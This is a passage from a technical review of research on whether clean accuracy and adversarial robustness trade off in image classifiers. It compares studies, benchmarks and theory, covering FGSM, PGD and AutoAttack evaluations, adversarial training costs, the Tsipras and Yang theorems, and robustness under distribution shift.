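Across all seven models, Pearson's r between accuracy and distortion is 0.75, so the more accurate models are mostly harder to fool. Among D, F and G, though, the more accurate a model is, the easier it is to fool, and a line fitted to only those three would suggest a steep trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

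The other 12 real models also fit poorly with a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 has a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, yet Su and colleagues found it among the easiest models to fool and AlexNet the hardest. In their results, robustness depended more on architecture than on size, and networks in the same family were about equally robust. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ changes. They were usually more accurate too. Accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152 in the ResNets, and from 69.8% with 22 layers to 80.4% with 96 in the Inception networks. These families are small, but they provide some evidence against a general trade-off.

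The frontier is still useful for checking whether a new design beats the best combinations of accuracy and robustness so far, as Su and colleagues recommended. They also found much the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. This rules out the possibility that weak models looked robust only because their averages excluded the harder images, which they had misclassified before any attack.

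The line can't be extended to more accurate models, though. The matching line for Euclidean distortion reaches zero at a clean accuracy of 85.2%, which would mean an attack could fool a model at that accuracy without changing the image. Several later models exceed 85.2%, and attacks on them still have to change the image.

Two years earlier, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*. They attacked eight ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, on 10,000 images that all eight classified correctly, and found that fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger changes to the image. For one tiger shark image, the largest change to any pixel rose from 1/255 for VGG-16 to 9/255 for ResNet-152. On the 2018 frontier, however, a VGG-16 is more robust than a 152-layer ResNet.

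The attacks probably explain much of this disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues used methods that needed little computation, which pick a direction from the original image and move along it until the label changes, whereas the 2018 study recomputed the direction at every step. A poor initial direction can make a network look more robust than it is. Other differences between the studies may also contribute. For example, the 2016 study used images from the training set and counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

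### A positive correlation across 326 models

The largest recent test on ImageNet agrees with the 2016 study. Hesse and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness across 326 public models. If the two scores have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the more accurate of two randomly chosen models is also the more robust one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

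Their robustness score is the geometric mean of the robustness ratios under two attacks, FGSM and PGD, with ε = 8/255:

score = √(FGSM ratio × PGD ratio)

A model that keeps 40% of its accuracy under FGSM and 2.5% under PGD therefore scores √(0.4 × 0.025) = 0.10, four times its ratio under PGD. So a model can get a respectable score partly by resisting FGSM, the weaker attack.

The definition of PGD in their appendix is unusual. It starts from the original image and repeats this step ten times:

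x_next = x_now + (8/255) · sign(∇ₓ L)

Unlike ordinary PGD, the version defined in the appendix moves by the full 8/255 at each step and never returns the image to within the budget. Under that formula, ten steps in the same direction could change a pixel by 80/255, almost a third of the brightness range. The formula may simplify what the software did, but the appendix gives no other definition.

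The pool also includes at least 11 adversarially trained models, which are typically less accurate and more robust than the rest. They lower the correlation, so it is probably a little higher than 0.44 among the normally trained models. Dividing by clean accuracy can also distort a correlation, but probably not by much here, because most clean accuracies lie within a few points of 80% while the robustness scores vary several-fold.

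Accuracy itself may have little to do with the correlation. The table shows three ResNets, each trained separately with a standard recipe and two newer ones, A3 and A1. The newer recipes combine heavier data augmentation, newer optimizers and a different training objective. A3 uses 100 passes through the training data, and A1 uses 600.

| Network | Standard: accuracy, score | A3: accuracy, score | A1: accuracy, score |
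|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70%, 0.03 | 68%, 0.17 | 71%, 0.27 |
| ResNet-34 | 73%, 0.03 | 73%, 0.27 | 76%, 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 76%, 0.03 | 78%, 0.34 | 80%, 0.55 |

With the standard recipe, a six-point increase in accuracy brings no visible gain in robustness. Even AlexNet, at 57% accuracy, has a robustness score of 0.04. ResNet-34 is as accurate with A3 as with the standard recipe, but its robustness score is nine times as high. If newer recipes tend to raise both accuracy and robustness, a pool of models trained with old and new recipes will show a positive correlation between the two, whether or not accuracy itself affects robustness.

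The score of 0.55 for the A1 version of ResNet-50 is also suspicious. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same pool scores only 0.36, even though its developers gave up 12 points of clean accuracy to make it resist attacks.

### The same models under AutoAttack

Hesse and colleagues then tested the models again with AutoAttack. The mean score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. These figures apparently leave out the top and bottom tenth of the models, since 11 models near 0.7 would alone push the standard deviation above 0.1. Nearly every model without adversarial training scored below 0.1. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.64, so the more robust model in a pair differs between them for roughly a quarter of all pairs.

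Averages over matched groups of models show which differences survived the stronger test:

| Change to the models | Models per group | Clean accuracy | Score, FGSM and PGD | Score, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe → A1 | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Supervised → self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
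| Supervised → semi-supervised training | 13 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Normal → adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |

The changes in the top three rows raise both clean accuracy and the score under FGSM and PGD, so they contribute to the positive correlation. Under AutoAttack, two of the three gains disappear and the A1 gain shrinks from 35 points to 2 points.

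In the last row, adversarially trained models do better on AutoAttack than on FGSM and PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test. This is probably because AutoAttack had a smaller budget. Hesse and colleagues don't give the budget alongside these results, but it can be estimated from a model that also appears in another paper. They report an AutoAttack score of 0.66 for an adversarially trained vision transformer with a clean accuracy of 73%. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), what appears to be the same model gets 73.4% of clean images right and 49.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ratio of 0.67. AutoAttack's budget was therefore probably 4/255, half the budget for FGSM and PGD.

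Every change allowed within 4/255 is also allowed within 8/255, so a model can't be more robust at the larger budget. If AutoAttack at 4/255 left the A1 models with 5% of their correct answers, then at most 5% could withstand every change allowed within 8/255. Yet to average 0.47 on the combined score, the models must have kept at least 22% under PGD, even if FGSM never fooled them. So for at least three quarters of the answers that survived PGD, the attack missed a change within 8/255 that would have fooled the model.

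### How an attack can miss

A gradient-based attack can fail like this in at least two ways. One is that rounding makes the gradient uninformative, a problem AutoAttack guards against. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its score for the right class is 2 higher than its score for the other, which gives the right class a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every image's label unchanged, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the other class's probability is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Rozsa and colleagues listed a gradient of exactly zero for every pixel as one of two ways their attacks could fail.

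Large steps can have the same effect even when the gradient is accurate. Suppose a pattern fools a network only when it changes each pixel by between 1/255 and 2/255, and the loss peaks at 1.5/255. At the original image the gradient points along the pattern, but a step of 8/255 goes far past the peak. The gradient there points back, so the next step restores the original image. After ten such steps the attack returns the original image, and the researcher records that the model resisted the attack. Smaller steps would have found the misclassification using a fraction of the perturbation budget.

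Nobody has shown which of these, if either, explains the A1 gap. Hesse and colleagues did not test for uninformative gradients. They suggest that better training moves the decision boundaries away from the images, but that should also have made the models harder for AutoAttack to fool, and better training helped very little against AutoAttack. A few extra runs would mostly settle the question. If PGD with smaller steps closed the gap, the step size was the problem. If PGD kept failing while the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded at the same budget, uninformative gradients would be the likely cause.

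PGD isn't always so far off. For 11 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports accuracies under PGD only 2.3 to 6.0 points above those under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 4/255. Those PGD runs used 100 steps, and the models were built to resist attacks. PGD scores for normally trained models need more checking. Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a network from being fully certain of any label, raised one MLP-Mixer's accuracy under PGD from 0.2% to 8.3%. It also helped against most of their other attacks, so part of that gain may be real.

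Hesse and colleagues defend the weaker attacks by arguing that AutoAttack is too strong to distinguish most of their models. They also cite criticism that its changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Their main point is fair, since most of the models score close to the minimum under AutoAttack. But the differences between models under a weak attack with a large budget partly reflect how well each model hinders that particular attack. Differences under a strong attack with a much smaller budget would be more informative about the models.

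### Matched training

Tang and colleagues come close to such a test. They trained 49 architectures for 100 passes each with the same data augmentation, then attacked them at budgets down to 0.5/255. Using the same training recipe should make a link between accuracy and robustness easier to see.

The link between accuracy and robustness does not hold at the top of the rankings. The five most accurate models were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 and Swin-B. The five most robust under AutoAttack were all transformers: ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 and ViTAE-T. No model is on both lists. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same accuracy and size, but WideResNet-101 kept 36.6% of its correct answers under PGD at 0.5/255, while RepVGG-B3 kept 23.7%. Against all the attacks combined, WideResNet-101 kept 9.6% and RepVGG-B3 kept 4.1%.

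Training ViT-B/16 with a recipe better suited to it made it more accurate but not harder to attack. The 100 passes used in the matched recipe may be too few for transformers, which would make them look less accurate than they are. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% accuracy with the matched recipe and 75.1% with the better-suited one. But the share of its correct answers that survived every attack at 0.5/255 fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Adversarial accuracy also fell slightly, from 14.8% to 14.0%.

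Within most families, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust, as with the deeper networks in the 2018 study. EfficientNets were an exception, becoming easier to fool under an ℓ∞ budget but harder under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets as they grew. Tang and colleagues suspect that image size is the reason, because larger EfficientNets take larger pictures. This is consistent with the geometry of an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to the same amount. A picture 260 pixels wide therefore allows a total Euclidean change 16% larger than a picture 224 pixels wide does.

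The ranking of models also depends on the attack and its strength. The standard vision transformer was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. A correlation between clean accuracy and robustness in one of these tests might therefore not hold in another.

Architecture searches allow an even stricter comparison, because all the networks in NAS-Bench-201 share one training recipe. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, the CIFAR-10 results include 408 networks with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions, and therefore the same number of parameters. Their accuracies, averaged over the attacks, still range from 20% to 41%, so rearranging the same parts can double adversarial accuracy. In most of the 20 best networks, the convolutions come one after another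 instead of side by side.

The paper also reports results for several search methods, which show whether someone could find the good arrangements by looking at clean accuracy. Each method tests at most 300 networks and keeps the best. The table shows the most successful one, local search, which starts from a network and keeps moving to better neighbours. All attacks use a budget of 1/255. APGD is one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

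| Accuracy (%) | Best of all 6,466 networks | Chosen by clean accuracy | Chosen by accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Square Attack | 73.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| FGSM | 69.2 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| PGD | 58.9 | 41.2 | 48.3 |
| APGD | 54.0 | 18.7 | 23.2 |

In these results, clean accuracy is a decent guide to robustness against weak attacks but a bad one against strong attacks. The first column gives the best result for each test separately, so no single network has all five. The network with the highest clean accuracy scores four or five points below the best against Square Attack and FGSM, but 35 points below the best against APGD. Choosing the network with the highest FGSM accuracy instead narrows the APGD gap by less than five points.

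These results cover only the winners of a search. Across the whole catalogue, designs that can barely learn could still produce a positive correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. The gaps may also differ in size on ImageNet.

### More training data

Developers often raise clean accuracy by training on more images, and researchers have recently claimed that this also protects against attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the average attack success rate.

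Most of that benefit seems to come from model size. Large datasets are usually used to train large models, and the two had a correlation of 0.59 in this pool. When both are included in the same fit, a tenfold increase in data lowers the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.5. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would therefore lower the rate by about two points, compared with 13 in the simpler fit. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time on average. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better.

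The word "attack" is also misleading here. The tests are random colour changes, geometric masks laid over the picture, manipulated objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of them uses the model's gradients to find a small harmful change, which Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work. Their results are therefore about corruptions and natural shifts, where more data and larger models often do improve robustness.

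The results are less encouraging for real adversarial attacks. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers trained on ImageNet with counterparts trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. The extra data raised clean accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84 but lowered the robustness score from 0.21 to 0.17 under FGSM and PGD, and from 0.09 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. The scores hardly changed for convolutional networks. Tang and colleagues also found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced robustness to their combined attacks for both kinds of network.

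### When nearly every model fails

Hesse and colleagues report that the statistically significant correlations in their pool led to the same conclusions under AutoAttack. So more accurate models still tended to rank higher, even though the accuracy of most of them had collapsed. The gaps between ranked models can be tiny, so it is easy to read too much into the ranking.

Under AutoAttack, the average standard model in the comparison keeps 3% of its correct answers and the average A1 model keeps 5%, giving adversarial accuracies of about 2.4% and 4.0%. The A1 model's adversarial accuracy is two thirds higher, and with enough test images the difference would be highly statistically significant. However, the attacker's success rate only drops from 97% to 95%. An attacker who needs only one success and can try two unrelated images succeeds 99.9% of the time against the standard model and 99.75%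 of the time against the A1 model.

Differences between models are larger at smaller budgets, but only at budgets too small to be a realistic limit on an attacker. The ViT-B/16 that kept 22.3% of its correct answers at 0.5/255 kept 0.06% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 0.5/255 is half the smallest change such a file can record, and an attacker who uploads a picture has no reason to stay within it.

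A small but consistent advantage can still give researchers a clue about which designs move the decision boundary farther from the images, but it offers little protection to someone deploying a classifier that people may try to fool. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the most accurate normally trained model is likely to fail on nearly every image, as are the less accurate ones.

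## Do adversarially trained models trade accuracy for robustness?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. At each step, the software attacks the current batch of training images, usually with a short version of PGD, and then adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss on the attacked images. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss L(x, y; θ). Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the budget:

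max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ no larger than ε

Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far, but it usually lowers clean accuracy. Whether accuracy and robustness are opposed depends on which networks are compared. Switching a network to adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by around eight points on ImageNet. Among published ImageNet models that have all had adversarial training, however, the more accurate ones are mostly more robust.

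### An example where the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus normal noise of variance 1, where η is very small.

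With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore gets better clean accuracy by using the weak features and ignoring the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other class, and averaging them gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always near +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95% accuracy.

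Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Consider the inputs where the strong feature and the weak average disagree. Without an attack, this happens 5% of the time and the weak features are right. Under attack it happens 95% of the time and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. If it goes with the strong feature in a share s of the disagreements, then (ignoring the rare mistakes of the weak average)

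clean accuracy = 100% − 5% × s

adversarial accuracy = 95% × s

| Share s settled by the strong feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 76 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an adversarial accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). More training data can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task.

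They also looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training a linear classifier on only the pixels most closely related to the label. This classifier was robust without adversarial training. As they added pixels less closely related to the label, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. In a separate experiment with neural networks, adversarial training *improved* clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. When data is scarce, the attacked images act as useful extra training examples. An ordinary network with plenty of data can learn to use the weak features, but adversarial training prevents it from relying on them.

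### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They measured the distance between images of different classes by the largest difference in any pixel value. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an attacker can change each pixel by less than r, the altered image will always be closer to the original than to any image of another class.

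| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images | Usual budget ε | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In all four datasets the smallest distance is more than twice the budget. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) also got 0.212 for CIFAR-10 in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. That distance would allow a change of up to 27/255 to every pixel, over three times the usual 8/255.

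Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists for any data separated in this way. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If each pixel changes by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

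The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the data. Tsipras and colleagues use normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, so their two classes overlap. They also let the attacker change each weak feature by as much as the distance between its class means. Yang and colleagues assume that there is a gap between the classes and that the attacker's changes are too small to cross it. Their measurements show that the benchmark images fit these assumptions better.

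But separation is a fairly weak condition. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two unrelated pictures will almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Building the perfect classifier would also require knowing every image that could belong to each class, which no training set provides. So the proof shows that these images don't force a trade-off, but not that a network can learn to avoid one. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can easily change, and would lose that accuracy if trained not to rely on them.

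Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that overfitting causes part of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 test images, an ordinary network reached 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack, while an adversarially trained one reached 83.5% and 43.5%. On the training images, the second network scored 99.8% without an attack and 93.5% under attack, so it was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much less so on new ones.

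Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. A strict trade-off would not have allowed both scores to rise. An ordinary network with dropout got 96.7% on clean images, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped against attacks but left the best TRADES network more than seven points below the ordinary one on clean images, and nobody has yet closed that gap with dropout.

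### What does adversarial training cost today?

*VanillaBench* provides the most complete figures. It covers 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards and subtracts an ordinary model's clean accuracy from that of each robust model. The result depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
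|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.88 points less accurate than the best ordinary model but only 9.48 points less accurate than the median one. The best ordinary model is CoCa, a 2022 image-text model with 91.0% clean accuracy. The leaderboard has no adversarially trained CoCa, and 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional training data, so the 17.88-point gap includes the effects of different architectures and data. It is still the relevant figure for a company that would otherwise deploy the most accurate model available.

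The last column comes closest to isolating the accuracy lost to adversarial training. For each robust model, *VanillaBench* identifies the underlying architecture and looks up its published accuracy after ordinary training. If none was published, it uses the accuracy of a related architecture, as it did for 94 of the 184 models it could match. Most CIFAR-100 matches rely on related architectures, and the gap there is 17.5 points across all matches but 14.0 across the ten direct ones. All 30 ImageNet models count as direct matches.

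Even the matched figures somewhat understate the accuracy cost in places. For ImageNet networks from the torchvision software library, *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy from the original training recipe rather than the improved one. Newer recipes add about four points for a ResNet-50, so this can understate the cost by that much when the robust model also benefited from modern training. On CIFAR-10, the large WideResNet-70-16 is matched to a much smaller related network, which probably understates the cost too.

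The results are similar for the 11 matched pairs of Hesse and colleagues, where clean accuracy was 8 points lower with adversarial training. Multiplying the AutoAttack ratios by clean accuracy gives adversarial accuracies of about 3% without adversarial training and 50% with it, a gain of about 47 points.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of all images is attacked, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when 47q is greater than 8(1 − q), which means q is above roughly 15%. Few classifiers face attacks that often. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs, so its designer might be tempted to forgo robustness. The break-even point is lower if a mistake caused by an attacker does more damage than an ordinary one, and it falls below 2% if the damage is ten times as great.

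The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has been shrinking. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. But progress seems to have stalled since, as the newest model was from 2024 when *VanillaBench* examined the leaderboard in July 2026. The top ImageNet entry, a modified Swin-L transformer, had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 entry had 93.6% and 75.3%.

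### Which adversarially trained models are more robust?

On the same leaderboards, robustness and clean accuracy tend to rise together among adversarially trained models. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 73.1% for all 30. On each of the other three leaderboards, the ten most robust models are 2 to 8 points more accurate than average.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists 17 RobustBench models for ImageNet, tested on a sample of 1,000 images from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Across these models, clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy are positively correlated (Pearson's r = 0.76, Spearman's rho = 0.73). Each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.9 points higher AutoAttack accuracy on average.

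| Models included | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.76 |
| Without the least robust model (a Swin-B from 2022) | 0.84 |
| Without one WideResNet-50-2 (from 2020) | 0.71 |
| Without both WideResNet-50-2 models | 0.66 |
| All 17 plus four others tested on the same images | 0.82 |

Removing a single model can change r by 0.08, but the correlation stays clearly positive. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.44 to 0.91 if the 17 models were independent, but many are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The models also all come from the 24 most robust on the leaderboard, so they provide little evidence about weakly defended models.

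Size explains much of the correlation. Thirteen of the 17 models belong to series that differ mainly in size, and in every series the larger models are better on both tests:

| Series, smallest to largest | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (4 models) | 73.4, 75.0, 77.1, 78.1 | 50.1, 53.6, 58.5, 60.5 |
| XCiT (3) | 74.5, 75.3, 75.8 | 43.1, 47.0, 49.6 |
| ViT (2) | 73.4, 76.8 | 49.5, 56.0 |
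| Swin, MIMIR training (2) | 77.6, 79.0 | 57.7, 61.4 |
| Swin, other training (2) | 79.1, 79.6 | 53.1, 55.5 |

Clean accuracy is a worse guide to robustness across series than within one. Of the 17 models, the one with the highest clean accuracy, a Swin-L at 79.6%, ranks only sixth under AutoAttack. The Swin-L from the MIMIR series has nearly the same clean accuracy but scores 5.9 points higher under attack. The three Swin-B models on the list have AutoAttack accuracies of 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%, even though they share an architecture.

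Developers can also move a model along the trade-off on purpose, because some training methods let them set how much weight to give to attacked images. Yang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.5 to 2 in one such method, robust self-training, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.9%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 39.6% to 41.8%. The correlation between clean accuracy and robustness would be negative across models that differ mainly in this setting and positive across models that differ mainly in size.

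### Mixing the two kinds of model

In Simpson's paradox, a trend appears within each of several groups but reverses when the groups are combined. This can easily happen when researchers pool normally and adversarially trained models. Suppose each of the 17 ImageNet models had a hypothetical, normally trained counterpart that was 8.5 points more accurate on clean images and kept 4% of its correct answers under AutoAttack. Both numbers are close to the averages reported above.

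| Pool | Pearson's r, clean against AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| 17 adversarially trained models | 0.76 |
| 17 normally trained twins | 1.00 |
| All 34 | −0.76 |

The correlation is perfect among the twins because they all keep the same share of their correct answers under attack. In the combined pool, the difference between the groups outweighs the trends within them, since the twins average 8.5 points higher on clean images and 48 points lower under attack. The −0.76 correlation therefore mostly reflects which models had adversarial training, and it is misleading for choosing a model within either group.

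The reversal also depends on which normally trained models are in the pool. If the 17 normally trained models were older networks with the same clean accuracies as the robust ones, the combined correlation would be 0.11. If adversarially trained models make up only a small part of the pool, they may not reverse its trend. They were a small part of the 326 models of Hesse and colleagues, where the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness was positive.

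Hesse and colleagues take their positive correlation as evidence against Tsipras and colleagues and in favour of Yang and colleagues, but it can't settle that dispute. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what any one classifier can achieve on a given task, and imperfect classifiers can improve a lot on both scores before reaching such a limit. In the example with the strong and weak features, a badly trained classifier with 60% clean accuracy and 50% adversarial accuracy could rise to 95% on both. Yang and colleagues show that a perfect classifier exists, which doesn't imply that more accurate networks will be more robust. The matched pairs are more direct evidence of how adversarial training affects accuracy, and they show that accuracy fell.

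### Attacks on shifted images

RobustBench attacks images that resemble the training data, but a deployed classifier may face attacks on images that don't, such as a foggy photograph or a drawing. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained, by attacking corrupted and naturally shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It used the MM5 attack, which gives similar results to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster.

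Adversarial accuracy on ordinary images predicted adversarial accuracy on shifted images, and for most shifts a straight line explained more than 90% of the variance. The fit was weaker for ImageNet-A and for noise, fog and contrast changes, and a few models were far from the line. One CIFAR-10 training method, HAT, lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy when the images also contained Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9 points.

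Clean accuracy was a much worse predictor of adversarial accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two across the full CIFAR-10 pool, and only a weak one on ImageNet. Yet the correlation is 0.85 among the 20 published CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison. These 20 include most of the leading methods, which have tended to improve on both scores over the years. The full pool includes hundreds of models that Li and colleagues trained themselves with varied methods and settings, and they attribute the lack of correlation to differences in how these models balance accuracy against robustness.

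Adversarial training makes clean accuracy a better predictor of how well models handle non-adversarial corruption, such as Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy explained about 80% of the variance in accuracy under Gaussian noise among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, but almost none among normally trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise hurts normally trained models by very different amounts, and that adversarial training reduces these differences.

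They also extended their trend lines to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on ordinary images:

predicted ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

The ceiling is 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. If the ImageNet ceiling holds, current methods improved until they are perfect on the standard test would still misclassify more than half of the shifted ImageNet pictures under attack.

The prediction assumes that a straight line fitted to plain percentages continues far beyond the data. In their CIFAR-10 results, one model has an adversarial accuracy of 43.3% on ordinary images and 25.3% on shifted ones, and another has 70.7% and 44.4%. A line through these points in percentages predicts 58% on shifted images for a model that reaches 90% on ordinary ones. A line through the same points on the logit scale predicts 68%, and it rises to 100% for a model with 100% adversarial accuracy on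 ordinary images. No existing model is close enough to 90% to show which line is right. For current models the two lines nearly agree, and both imply that a gain of ten points on ordinary attacked images comes with a gain of about seven on shifted ones.

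## Does one kind of robustness predict another?

Clean accuracy can rank classifiers correctly for corruptions, natural shifts and attacks only if all three kinds of test put the classifiers in much the same order. If two robustness scores have a correlation of r with each other, a third quantity that correlates equally with both can reach a correlation of at most

√((1 + r) / 2)

If two robustness scores have a correlation of r = 0.65, no single predictor can have a correlation above 0.91 with both. This limit falls to 0.71 for two uncorrelated scores and 0.58 for three. If the kinds of robustness vary separately, no single predictor, including clean accuracy, can work well for all of them.

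### What remains after removing clean accuracy

Djolonga and colleagues compared 39 models from 12 groups that differed in design or training method. Their tests included corrupted images, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames, but no adversarial attacks. All the scores were highly rank-correlated with one another.

This could happen simply because every score rises with clean accuracy. Two scores that each have a correlation of 0.9 with clean accuracy, and are otherwise unrelated, still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The researchers therefore removed the part that clean accuracy explains and analysed the rest:

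1. For each robustness score, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score from ImageNet accuracy.
2. They subtracted the predicted score from each model's actual score. The difference, called a residual, is positive if the model does better on that test than its clean accuracy suggests.
3. They ran a principal component analysis on the residuals. This finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then a second combination, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. These combinations are called components.
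4. They shuffled the values for each test among the models, separately for each test, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Shuffling destroys any link between the tests, so the repeats show how large each component can get by chance.

The last step matters because the first component always looks important. With 39 models and eight unrelated tests of equal variance, it would typically account for nearly a quarter of the variation instead of an eighth, because it is defined as the combination of tests that varies most in the sample.

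Only the first component was significantly larger than in the shuffled data. The simplest interpretation is that models that score higher than predicted on one test tend to do so on others. More training data is a plausible cause. When the researchers trained a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as many steps, its errors fell by 20–30% on most of the robustness tests.

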